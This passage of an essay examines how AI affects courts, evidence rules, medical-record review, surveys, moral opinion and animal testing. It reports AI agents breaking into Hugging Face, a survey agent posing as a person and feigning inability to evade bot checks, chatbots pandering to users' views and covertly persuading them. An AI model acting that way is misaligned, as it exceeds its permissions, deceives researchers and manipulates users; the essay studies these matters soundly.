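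AI developers are subject to discovery too. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the case reaches discovery, the state can demand OpenAI's internal messages and test records.

### Invented cases

AI has also added false material to court records, because lawyers and litigants sometimes cite earlier decisions that chatbots made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings on the problem, which contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline and does not consider invented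 citations a major problem.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older cases since then, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

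The database also omits errors that judges miss, since it generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). A chatbot's misstatement of a real decision is harder to catch than a decision that doesn't exist. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and they are the least able to check a chatbot's claims.

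### Lawsuits without lawyers

The number of new lawsuits is a bigger problem for judges than invented citations. For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11 percent of American federal civil cases, not counting prisoners' petitions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to describe what happened in the required form. There was almost no increase in patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

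Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, 1 percent of those from 2023, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. AI therefore probably contributed to the increase. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved this, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, which left no group without them for comparison.

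AI can help people who represent themselves in court. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a litigant named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calls AI a "game changer". In Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, a writer who worked at a firm that defends against pro se suits recalls filings that looked more and more professional but were still legally unsound.

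*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked at complaints filed by people without lawyers and compared those that showed signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The AI-drafted ones cited more law and came more often from people with no earlier case in the sample. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs won no more often. AI seems to help more with complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, probably because a bank can refund a fee when a clear letter persuades it. A judge has to dismiss even a clear complaint if the law offers no remedy.

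More people can get a hearing even when the dismissal rate rises. Suppose a court receives 100 such complaints a month and dismisses 54. With AI, people then file 50 more, of which the court dismisses 61 percent, or about 30. The number that get past the first stage rises from 46 to about 66. But the judge now has 150 complaints to read, and may read each less carefully.

Courts show signs of such a strain. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that takes court time. Shah and Levy compare the courts with Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that temporarily stopped taking submissions in 2023 after AI-written stories flooded in. Federal courts can't stop taking filings, and only Congress can give them more permanent judges.

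The share of cases that plaintiffs win is a poor measure of how well lawsuits expose a mistaken consensus. The law usually reflects what most people believe, so a lawsuit against an accepted practice is likely to fail. Such a lawsuit can still frighten officials, as Willie Mallory's did, but she got a jury trial. Institutions have less to fear from complaints when they expect a judge to dismiss most of them after a quick look.

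Both studies leave out prisoners' petitions, so they can't show whether AI helps people in custody. A prisoner without internet access can't use a chatbot and may wait longer for a judge who is busy with other people's filings.

### Rules for machine-made evidence

American federal courts have not yet adopted a special rule for AI evidence. Under Rule 702, an expert witness must have enough facts and use reliable methods properly. A party could try to avoid these requirements by presenting a program's conclusion without an expert, which would leave the other side with nobody to cross-examine. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the program's output, though not to the output of "basic scientific instruments", according to Law360. The rule would cover, for example, software that judges whether two works are similar enough to infringe copyright. It might also cover an AI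 system's conclusion that a company's emails never mention a danger, although the emails themselves could still be admitted as ordinary evidence.

The proposal attracted more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. In June 2026 the evidence committee's parent committee sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the evidence committee planned a small conference on the proposal for autumn 2026.

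Deepfakes are a separate problem, because the party presenting one claims it is a genuine recording, not a program's conclusion. By May 2026 the evidence committee had worked on a possible amendment over six meetings. Under the existing rule, a recording can go to the jury if there is enough evidence for a reasonable juror to think it genuine, such as testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice. But an honest witness could easily mistake a cloned voice for the real one.

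Under a draft the committee considered in 2025, the party objecting to a recording would first have to offer evidence that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Without the first step, an accused institution could call every damaging recording fake and leave its accusers to pay for the experts. But that step also burdens a poor defendant who faces a convincing fake and cannot afford an expert.

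### Harm in doctors' notes

Harms are often missing from statistics because nobody collects the right figures. Hospital notes contain a great deal about patients, but researchers usually count diagnosis codes because reading the notes takes too long.

In *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events*, Sun, Heemelaar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could read the notes instead. They studied cancer drugs called immune checkpoint inhibitors, which can make the immune system attack healthy organs. Human reviewers had already judged whether each of 7,555 hospital admissions was due to such a reaction. The researchers had the model check relevant passages from each patient's records for damage to the colon, liver, lungs or heart.

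On average, the model found 94.7 percent of the real cases, compared with 68.7 percent for diagnosis codes. It wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of admissions without the reaction, while the codes wrongly flagged 7.6 percent. It did about as well on records from a second institution. The model took under ten seconds per patient, while a human reviewer took about fifteen minutes.

When a harm is rare, even a false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent can make most of a model's flags wrong. About 2 percent of the admissions, or 151, were due to inflammation of the colon. At the average rates, the model would find 143 of these and also flag about 466 of the other 7,404 admissions, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be right. It could still save a lot of work, because checking the 609 flagged admissions by hand would take about 150 hours, compared with nearly 1,900 hours for all 7,555.

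A hospital could run such a search every week and notice a rise in a known side effect long before anyone published a study. This would not necessarily get a dangerous drug withdrawn sooner, because quicker reports of harm have not led to quicker withdrawals in the past.

The researchers also told the model what to look for, and doctors already recognized that harm. A doctor who believed in pseudoaddiction would have written in his notes that the patient needed more pain relief. The lobotomy patients in Bristol whom staff recorded as "improved" would probably have counted as successes. A language model might find that many of the "improved" patients had stopped talking to their families, but only if somebody had written that down and somebody thought to ask about it.

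### Surveys that machines answer

Surveys can reveal harms that no institution records, and they are the main way to tell whether public opinion has changed. Many researchers now recruit people online and pay them a small sum to answer. They catch careless respondents and simple bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer.

The political scientist Sean Westwood tested how well these checks work against AI in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). He built an agent that took on an invented person's age, education and politics, remembered its earlier answers and wrote in a style that fit that person. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. Some questions are meant to expose machines by setting tasks that a language model can do and most people can't. The agent pretended it couldn't do them.

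Westwood estimated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. So few would have been enough because the polls were close. If 735 of 1,500 people favour one candidate and 720 the other, 16 fake supporters put the second candidate ahead.

The agent could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it, even without being told to. This is particularly dangerous for research on rare harms. If 10 of 1,000 real respondents report a harm, adding 20 fake ones who also report it roughly triples the rate. Adding 20 who deny it would lower the rate only slightly.

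Westwood showed what an agent can do but didn't measure how many already answer surveys. Interviewers who visit people at home, as the General Social Survey's traditionally have, would be much harder to fool. But such surveys are expensive, and a small group that suspects it has been harmed is more likely to be able to afford an online survey.

### Surveys without respondents

Some researchers have deliberately replaced respondents with a language model, asking it to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, race and political party would. This is cheap and works well for some questions. In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), Kim and Lee trained a model on the General Social Survey's answers from 68,846 Americans between 1972 and 2021, then used it to estimate public opinion in years when the survey had not asked a particular question. When tested on answers they had held back, the model's estimates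 had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones, where 1 would be perfect. This method could help date past changes in opinion, such as the rise in support for same-sex marriage. For questions the model had never seen in any year, the correlation fell to 0.67.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as people with the same characteristics as respondents to a national election survey. Its average ratings of political and social groups were close to the real ones, but its answers varied too little. About 48 percent of the relationships between people's characteristics, such as age or party, and their opinions differed significantly from those in the real survey, and about a third of those went in the wrong direction.

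These weaknesses matter most for two things that someone looking for a mistaken consensus needs to know. The first is whether opinion has changed since the model's training data was collected. Surveys up to 2021 showed support for same-sex marriage rising for decades, so a model trained only on those surveys would have had little basis for predicting the recent fall among Republicans.

The other is whether a practice is harming a small group. Suppose doctors sterilized 3 percent of a clinic's patients without their consent and nobody has written about it. A model that always gives the most likely answer will produce a thousand reports that nothing happened. If its answers are more varied, a few may describe abuse, but their number will depend on what its training data contains about other clinics. The real patients could have reported the operations, or at least that they could not have children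 and did not know why.

New information from real people can make simulations better, but it still has to be collected. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which predicted their answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

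If a psychologist in 1956 had used the psychiatric literature to simulate thirty homosexual men, the simulation would probably have produced thirty unhappy patients. Evelyn Hooker had to find the men whom that literature left out.

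## Does AI preserve dissent and hasten replacement?

Evelyn Hooker found those men partly because she was willing to doubt what her profession believed. Evidence against a consensus has no effect until somebody thinks the consensus might be wrong. If most people come to form their opinions with help from the same few AI systems, fewer of them may be willing to doubt a consensus as she did.

In most of the eight cases, experts at the time supported the mistaken view. In 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested how the most widely used chatbots shape conversations about politics and society. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Today this tendency probably corrects more errors than it spreads. But in 1950 a chatbot with the same tendency would have told a worried mother that lobotomy was a respectable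 treatment whose inventor had just won a Nobel Prize.

### How a belief could lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an error could become permanent. Lock-in means that a society's beliefs have become very hard to revise, whether or not they are correct. A language model learns what people believe from their writing and from their ratings of its answers. It repeats those beliefs to its users, who take it for an independent authority and become more confident. Developers then train the next model on what these more confident people write.

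The users mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that opioids seldom addict pain patients, and the developer trains a new model on her messages and those of thousands of colleagues. A year later, she asks the new model about addiction and gets an answer that matches her view. She treats it as a second opinion, although it is partly based on her own messages.

Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model with one AI and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate some unknown number. Each person keeps making imperfect observations of it. They report their beliefs to the AI, which pools them and tells everyone the result. The weight λ₁ measures how much the AI trusts each person's belief, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group locks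 in on a false value if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the share of the AI's confidence that returns to it after passing through its users once. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so slightly more trust on either side is enough for lock-in. If the product is below 1, the influence of old beliefs fades, and new observations lead everybody to the truth. If it is above 1, that influence grows with every round while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so the earliest beliefs eventually outweigh all later evidence.

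The theorem guarantees that the group will be wrong, but the error may be small. In the mathematical model, people's errors are random, so the early average of a large crowd would usually be close to the truth. Lock-in is more dangerous when early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction and better evidence comes later, as happened with Porter and Jick's letter about addiction in hospital patients. Qiu and colleagues also concede that people may trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge that AI gets from elsewhere would work against lock-in. The people in their model also never talk to one another, so no one can do what Thomas Clarkson did when he went round the ports.

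The researchers simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. The copies held opinions on four contested questions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that was really summarizing those opinions. On all four questions, the copies' opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority.

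### What 838,000 conversations show

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through one website over about a year. Software extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Two concepts picked at random from a varied set of messages should be far apart in the tree. The main tests used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

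If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. Support for the first prediction was mixed, since variety in these moral and political concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The second had stronger support, since the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a version change, but only two were statistically significant.

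The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They also did not directly measure what they fear, because WildChat records which subjects people raised with a chatbot, not their beliefs about those subjects. Users who ask about fewer moral questions may still disagree about all of them.

### Models trained on past centuries

A year earlier, Tianyi Qiu had helped propose a remedy in *ProgressGym*. Developers usually train a model on people's present preferences, which include the moral errors common at the time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI should learn how moral views change. They trained 18 language models on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, with a small and a large model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The models stand in for the people of each century, much as language models stand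 in for survey respondents in other research.

*ProgressGym* uses these models to set an AI system three tasks. The first is to keep up as the simulated people's values change from one century to the next, and the second is to predict later values from earlier ones. In the third, the AI and the simulated people influence each other, and the researchers check whether the people's values still develop roughly as they did in history.

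The researchers compared methods that retrain the AI on each century's values with methods that project past trends forward. Neither was consistently better. Projecting the latest trend in a straight line generally did worse than either retraining alone or using a more complicated projection. The researchers describe the results as exploratory and say the historical models have limited ability to reflect how values changed.

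The models have other problems as historical evidence. The researchers built them by training Llama 3 on old texts, but Llama 3 had already been trained on much of the modern internet, so the sixteenth-century model may contain knowledge of later history. About two-thirds of the collection is legal text, and the people the law treated worst wrote very little of it.

The second task has a deeper problem. It scores a prediction by how close it comes to the values of later centuries, which is a fair test of forecasting, but the researchers call it a measure of progress. Between 1890 and 1927, educated Americans became more favourable to eugenics. An AI system that projected this trend from 1890 would have scored well against the values of 1927, and it would have recommended sterilizing Carrie Buck.

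### Whether people are becoming more alike

Several researchers have tried to measure whether AI is narrowing what people write, which is harder than it looks. The usual method converts texts to lists of numbers and compares them, as the opioid archive's Page Finder does. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), by Fengming Liu and Shu, shows that one of Liu's earlier results was mostly an artifact of this method. Liu had reported that conservatives on Reddit began to sound more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

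The program Liu had used rates long texts as more alike than short ones, regardless of content. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter for years and stopped shrinking around when ChatGPT came out. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, the random comments still reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. A change in length also produced an apparent convergence after ChatGPT on two technical question-and-answer sites. With length controlled for, neither Reddit camp became more uniform after ChatGPT. The two camps had moved closer together between 2019 and 2022, and then stopped.

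Liu and Shu also rechecked an experiment in which some people received AI-generated ideas for a short story, and confirmed that those people's stories were more alike. So AI can make its users' work more similar, although Liu and Shu did not find this effect in the public forums they examined.

The effect on arguments may depend on how much of the writing people leave to AI. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five could use a chatbot. About half of these hardly used it to produce text, and their essays were much like those of people without one. The 27 who relied heavily on it wrote essays that closely resembled one another, and the share of their essays that took no side was 69 percent higher than among people without a chatbot. These heavy users felt that their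 essays were less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

People chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write. A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three AI models use a human expert's comments to revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The students' own revisions of the same drafts made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly towards supporting the cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready. A model asked only to correct the grammar added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

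A dissenter who asks AI to tidy up a complaint could lose part of it in the same way. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues found that AI autocomplete can nudge people's views on social issues even if they ignore its suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

### How far chatbots move moral views

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could deliberately change people's moral judgments. They studied 53 people, mostly students in their early twenties, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read about mildly bad acts, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of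 the eight rounds the chatbot tried to change the rating, and in the other four it chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue that an act was less bad if the rating was above 5, and worse if it was below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The low ratings in the analysis came from only 26 participants, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the chats about other subjects. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

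The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme first answers tend to drift that way on their own, which could explain the shift. The other four rounds cannot rule this out because they averaged high and low ratings together, which would largely have cancelled out any drift. Teng and colleagues report that a separate analysis excluded this explanation, but the study has other limits. Six people did not return after two weeks, and few people have deep convictions about the acts they rated, so becoming half a point more lenient about a strict teacher is not comparable to changing one's mind about something like slavery.

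A chatbot can also shift people's priorities without being instructed to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice for strangers facing a dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner did not want to live. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. Others only read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal goals, and less to obligations to others, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale.

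The effect had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, a few minutes later. People's values and advice also did not become detectably more alike, which is possible because a group can move in one direction without its members getting closer together. However, with 50 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest convergence. Three companies' models moved people in the same direction, which matters because competition between companies protects dissent only if their models differ.

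The largest of these tests, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

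This makes secret manipulation less worrying. A user who asks about recipes and spreadsheets gives a chatbot few chances to bring up economic policy, and can decline an openly persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks at the field as a whole and finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

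But a shift that is small for a political campaign could be large compared with the usual pace of moral change. Support for same-sex marriage, one of the fastest shifts on record, grew by about 1.7 points a year. If a chatbot could add another point every eight weeks, it would move opinion by 6.5 points a year. Nobody has shown that the effect accumulates this way, and an eight-week study can't show whether it does. The lock-in hypothesis is about influence over years, whether or not anyone intends it.

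### Hearing the minority's case

The same abilities could help dissenters. By 1949 a family considering a lobotomy could have read Gösta Rylander's interviews with patients' relatives, but only if they had heard of the interviews and could get a medical publication. A chatbot trained on such work can explain the case against an operation in seconds, in whatever language the family speaks. John Fryer risked his career when he spoke to the psychiatrists, but nobody has to take that risk for a chatbot to answer. And if one open conversation can move opinion by 21 points, chatbots make it easier than ever for a minority with a good argument to persuade people.

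Some evidence suggests that AI is better at creating doubt than certainty. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI system could strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations with the system reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of increasing it. A simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), suggests that a neutral model influences like-minded groups more than mixed ones, possibly because it introduces a view they lack. If so, such a model might have had more influence in a hospital where all the doctors believed in lobotomy than in one where they disagreed.

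But doubt weakens dissenters too. Frank Kameny needed to be very sure of himself to spend years telling psychiatrists, and many other gay people, that they were wrong. Most people also have no reason to ask for the case against something they take for granted, and when they do ask, a chatbot may tell them what they already think. According to *AI Pandering*, chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations with simulated users. A chatbot that did this would have agreed with both Kameny and his opponents.

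Some researchers have built tools for groups instead of individuals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the best-known test, of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a public question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those rankings to pick a winner. The members criticize the winning statement, and the model revises it.

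In experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. The successful statements included dissenters' views while respecting the majority's position. Participants' opinions also tended to move closer together.

Whether that is a good result depends on who was right. In 1970, an AI tool built to find common ground between psychiatrists and activists might have proposed that homosexuality was a mild disorder which doctors should treat with compassion. Many people on both sides could have accepted that statement, even though it was wrong. Kameny wanted the diagnosis removed, and he got psychiatrists to listen by seizing a microphone. A tool that chooses statements by how widely people will endorse them leaves out this kind of challenge, which Elizabeth Anderson calls contention.

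*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a different standard, the deliberative poll, in which citizens read balanced briefing material and discuss it before giving their opinions. Conversations with six language models changed people's beliefs in much the same way as these polls had. That is a good sign if the briefing material is fair, but it may not be when the experts who write it share a mistaken view. In Sweden in 1935, for example, doctors who supported sterilization would presumably have written the material on that subject.

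### A new model every few months

Cohort replacement takes decades because people live a long time, but developers replace chatbots much faster. During the year that WildChat covers, its website switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twice each. A developer can replace a model that has absorbed a moral error without waiting decades, and a retired model cannot keep newcomers out of a field as an eminent scientist can.

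Replacing a model differs from replacing a human generation in two ways. First, when a developer retires a model, everyone who learned from it is still alive and voting, so public opinion changes only if people learn something different from the new model. Second, a single company chooses a new chatbot's values, whereas a generation is brought up by millions of families, schools and friends who disagree about how to do it and often fail to pass on their own views. A better comparison is a country where one publisher writes all the school textbooks and reissues them several times a year, so it can correct or introduce a mistake very quickly.

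Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, a document that describes the character and values it wants the models to have and that it uses to train them. The company acknowledges there that training is imperfect and that a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical principles, so that people can find and correct such flaws. It also writes that it does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's own mistakes or those of its time, and that it hopes a model that sees further than people do will persuade them by legitimate argument.

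These aims conflict when the model is right and the people overseeing it are wrong. Claude may object and refuse to take part, but the constitution tells it, at least for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Peter Buxtun's internal complaints did not stop the Tuskegee study, which ended only after he went to a reporter. A model that followed the constitution in his position would not have gone to the reporter without permission.

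Anthropic's reason is that it does not yet trust the model's judgment enough, and the day-care cases support this caution. The McMartin interviewers were also sure they had discovered a hidden wrong, and a model that made the same mistake could make it in thousands of conversations at once. But under this policy, correcting a shared moral error still depends on people, and on whether the model's objections reach anyone outside the company.

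The constitution also asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions and to avoid pushing its own opinions on the many people it talks to. This protects minorities whose disagreement is already well known more than it protects those whose views hardly anyone takes seriously, as was true of Kameny's view in 1960.

### Substitutes for animal tests

AI could end a practice without changing anyone's opinion of it, by supplying the kind of affordable alternative that Nigel Pleasants considers decisive. Animal testing is a likely candidate. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. The agency wants companies to rely more on computer models, including AI models, that predict whether a drug is toxic, and on miniature organs grown from human cells.

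The FDA is starting with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins designed to bind to one particular target, such as a molecule on a cell's surface. Animal tests often fail to predict how people will react to them. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody at a dose about 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated.

For some simpler tests, software may already be about as good as animals. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues examined repeated animal tests of the same chemicals for hazards such as skin irritation. A second test gave the same result as the first 78 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the hazard. Their program predicts a chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals. Its accuracy, averaged across dangerous and harmless substances, was 80 to 95 percent. But it had learned mostly from old animal tests, so it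 was partly predicting how animals would react. If animals are a poor guide to human patients, a program that predicts animals' reactions perfectly will be an equally poor guide.

AI can invent substitutes for a practice and also serve as a medium for discussing it, and these two roles can have opposite effects. A program that predicts toxicity can spare a monkey even if every chatbot defends animal testing. If chatbots instead convinced millions of people that such tests are cruel, toxicologists would still need another way to check a drug. Inventing substitutes may well matter more for victims who cannot testify. In 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests of new drugs, but companies kept using them, partly because they had no alternative that they expected regulators to accept.

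Replacing animal tests with a cheaper, more accurate substitute doesn't settle whether the tests were morally wrong. The FDA mentions animal welfare, but it also promises safer medicines, faster approval and lower costs. A company that switches for those reasons could go back to monkeys for any drug on which the software performs badly. The argument that animals are poor models of human patients also gives no reason to spare the more than 80 billion land animals that people kill for food each year.
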